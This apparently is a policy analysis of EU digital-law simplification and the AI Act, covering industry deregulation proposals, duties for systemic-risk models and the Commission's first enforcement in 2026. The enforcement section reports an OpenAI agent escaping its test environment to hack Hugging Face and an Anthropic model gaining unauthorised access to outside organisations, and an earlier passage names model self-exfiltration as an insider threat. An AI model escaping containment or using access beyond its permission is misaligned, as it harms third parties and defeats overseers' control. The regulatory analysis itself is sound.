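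Adding independent safety checks catches more faults but also blocks more harmless products. Suppose four laws each wrongly stop 20% of harmless products, independently of one another. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of harmless products would reach customers. Digital laws seldom block a product outright, though. Most let a firm proceed if it does the required work, so the usual result is a higher cost or a later launch.

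ICLE also proposes that, in the review, the Commission should be willing to change or scrap a rule if the evidence shows that it does harm or if its claimed benefits are uncertain. This test suits a law with ten years of data. The AI Act's high-risk duties would fail it, because nobody can measure the benefits of duties that do not yet apply. Rules against rare disasters would be even harder to justify under this test, because their benefits stay uncertain for as long as the rules work.

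The German think tank cep objects to trimming for a different reason. Its *EU Digital Fitness Check* argues that if the Commission only fine-tunes existing provisions, it stays trapped by its earlier choices and avoids a fresh start. The paper suggests that officials could use language models to help find overlaps by comparing the texts of many laws.

### Groups that want enforcement first

The civil-liberties network Liberties wants the Commission to enforce existing law, publish guidance, carry out full impact assessments and consult properly "before even contemplating changes" (Liberties (2026)). It calls rights the constitutional foundation of EU digital law, not red tape.

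Under its own principles, the Commission should "evaluate first", but it proposed the two omnibuses on the same day that it began asking for evidence about the whole system. This objection is stronger for the data omnibus than for the AI Omnibus. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so an evaluation could have measured how useful reports of minor data breaches are before the Commission proposed to end them. The high-risk AI duties had not yet applied, so there was nothing to evaluate. That was a reason to leave them alone or postpone them, but not to narrow them.

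Not everyone outside industry opposes the exercise. In its *Consultation “Digital Fitness Check”* (2026), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique accepts that the laws have become complex and sometimes inconsistent. It wants the Commission to use the check to make them more coherent and effective, not to deregulate.

### Which proposals would reach the AI Act

| Proposal | From | How it would work | Likely effect on protection |
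|---|---|---|---|
| A GDPR assessment also satisfies the AI Act | CCIA Europe | One law stands in for another | Little loss if the AI Act's extra questions stay |
| Raise the computing threshold for the strictest model rules | CCIA Europe | Delegated act | Fewer models covered |
| Take simple rule-based software off the high-risk list | CCIA Europe | Narrower coverage | Small, since the Act's definition of AI already leaves out most of it |
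| Limit the high-risk list to "material, demonstrable risks" | Meta | Narrower coverage | Potentially large |
| Let authorities inspect source code only with a court's oversight | CCIA Europe | Weaker enforcement | Slower cases; inspection is already a last resort |
| More central coordination by the Commission | Meta | Supervision by fewer authorities | Could go either way |
| No new AI-specific laws until the Act is fully working | CCIA Europe | A freeze, as under REFIT | Gaps stay open |

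Only the first of these mainly removes a duplicate. Meta does have evidence for central coordination, noting that by early 2026, 19 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities. Its narrower high-risk list is more worrying because of the word "demonstrable". A firm usually learns that its recruitment software rejects older applicants by examining the data and the results, and the high-risk duties would require it to do so.

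One recommendation that could raise protection is CCIA Europe's call for a new impact assessment whenever negotiators make a substantial change late in the process. The association is concerned about new burdens, but the same rule would have covered the decision to remove machinery from the AI Act's direct scope.

### What the most capable models must do

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can dispute this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. CCIA Europe argues that negotiators chose the threshold late and without analysis, and that it now captures commonplace commercial models. The Act partly supports this argument, because it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time and requires the Commission to update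 the threshold as technology changes.

Progress can also be a reason to lower the computation threshold. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2027 would match one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ in 2024. A model that can help an attacker break into a hospital network remains dangerous when a stronger one appears. The dispute is therefore about whether "systemic" should refer to models near the top in ability or to any model that is dangerous, however it compares with others.

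All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the firms that build on them, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
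- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

These sentences are short, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, providers must set out in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. They must generally use outside evaluators as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

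Signing is voluntary. A firm that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's four duties and show by other means that it does. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could have approved a code by implementing act and given it "general validity", which would have bound every provider in the EU. The AI Omnibus removed that power. There is a fair argument for keeping codes voluntary, since a text that outside experts draft and firms choose to sign could otherwise have become law without a vote in Parliament. Signatories might also have bargained harder over the text if they had expected it to bind them permanently.

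The drawback is that there is now no direct way to make the code's details, such as outside evaluation, binding on a company that declines them. If Meta released a model that crossed the threshold, the AI Office would have to argue from the Act's general wording that Meta's own methods were inadequate.

### What overlaps and what has no twin

| Duty for models with systemic risk | Nearest duty in another EU law | What only the AI Act covers |
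|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk assessment by very large platforms under the Digital Services Act | Models outside such platforms; weapons and loss of control |
| Secure the model and its computers | Cyber-risk management under NIS2, for cloud services and data centres among others | Theft of the model by insiders, or by the model itself |
| Report serious incidents | Reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA | Reports from the firm whose model caused the harm |
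| Evaluate the model | None | All of it |

The rules for the most powerful models overlap most closely with platform law. Under the preamble to the 2024 AI Act, if a model is part of a very large platform that complies with the Digital Services Act, authorities should presume that it also meets the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that platform law does not cover. The exception is important because platform assessments deal with matters such as illegal content, elections and the well-being of minors. They start from a service and its users, but a model can do harm before it has any users.

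Merging the cybersecurity rules would be feasible. Many developers rent their computers from cloud firms that follow NIS2, and good access controls protect a model much as they protect a bank's records. A shared rule would need to add protection against insider threats, which under the code of practice include a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

The laws on incident reporting cover different parts of the same event. If an AI agent breaks into a company, NIS2 or the GDPR may require the victim to report what it lost. The AI Act requires a report from the developer, who knows why the agent did it and whether other copies might do the same. One form could serve both purposes, but it would need to include both the victim's and the developer's information. The deadlines also differ. The code gives a provider two days to report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure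 and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

No other EU law requires companies to test a model for dangerous abilities or a tendency to escape control. Laws against hacking punish people who intend to break in, and when an autonomous agent breaks in, there may be no such person. If the EU removed the duty to test, no second check of the kind in the earlier calculation would make up for the loss, and every such fault would be left to the developer's own judgement.

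### The incidents of 2026 and the first enforcement

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
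4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The Digital Services Act would allow twice as much.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Weeks later, the Commission used its new powers for the first time and asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the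 AI Act, which suggests that the reporting duty worked at least once.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

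In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny. In November the Commission sent further questions. It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

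Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*), and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of the law's limits. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment may run on a model that the company has not released. However, the preamble treats some internal uses as equivalent to a release, including those that affect people's rights in the EU, and signatories to the code are also expected to manage risks during development. If courts took the narrow view, closing the gap would require a new law, which the freeze on AI legislation that CCIA Europe wants would prevent.

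In an open letter, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to fully enforce the Act. As Uuk summarises it, they want the Commission to follow its questions with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to check those declarations, for example on the computation used in training and on test results.

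### Where the politics stand

At the Commission, Virkkunen is leading both the "deep cleaning" of digital law and the first enforcement of the AI Act. In its 2027 work programme, the Commission lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents" hacking other systems alongside Russian attacks and wildfires, and also promises further simplification. Digital-rights groups, unlike industry, think the simplification drive already goes too far, as Stan reported in July.

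The Commission could make recruitment software cheaper to certify and still closely supervise the few companies with the most capable models. It seems to be taking this approach now, and it is also seeking support abroad. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported after the US midterm elections that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened President Trump would make agreement easier.

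### Merger or weak enforcement

A higher threshold is more likely than a merger to weaken these rules. The equivalence clause in the AI Omnibus covers only high-risk systems, and the duties that matter most for safety have no counterpart in other laws to merge with. CCIA Europe proposes raising the threshold rather than folding the duties into another law. A higher threshold would release the models below it from all four duties at once. The Commission could raise it by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council could only veto. After the summer's incidents, though, a large increase would be hard to defend in public.

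Weak enforcement is more likely, because it requires no decision. The AI Office is the only enforcer, has few staff and depends on what companies tell it. Its first cases involve American firms, and the US government has already threatened tariffs over EU digital fines. The Commission's record with other laws also suggests that it will move slowly. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At that pace, a case that began in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028, after companies had released several more generations of models.

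However, the AI Office sent questions within weeks of gaining its powers, told two of the best-known AI companies that their answers were inadequate, and asked again. The Irish data protection regulator has often taken years to get that far. But asking questions takes the least effort of the office's four powers, and a company can keep answering them for a long time. Stronger evidence would be an evaluation of a model by the office's own experts or an order to reduce a particular risk. As of early December 2026, the office had announced neither.
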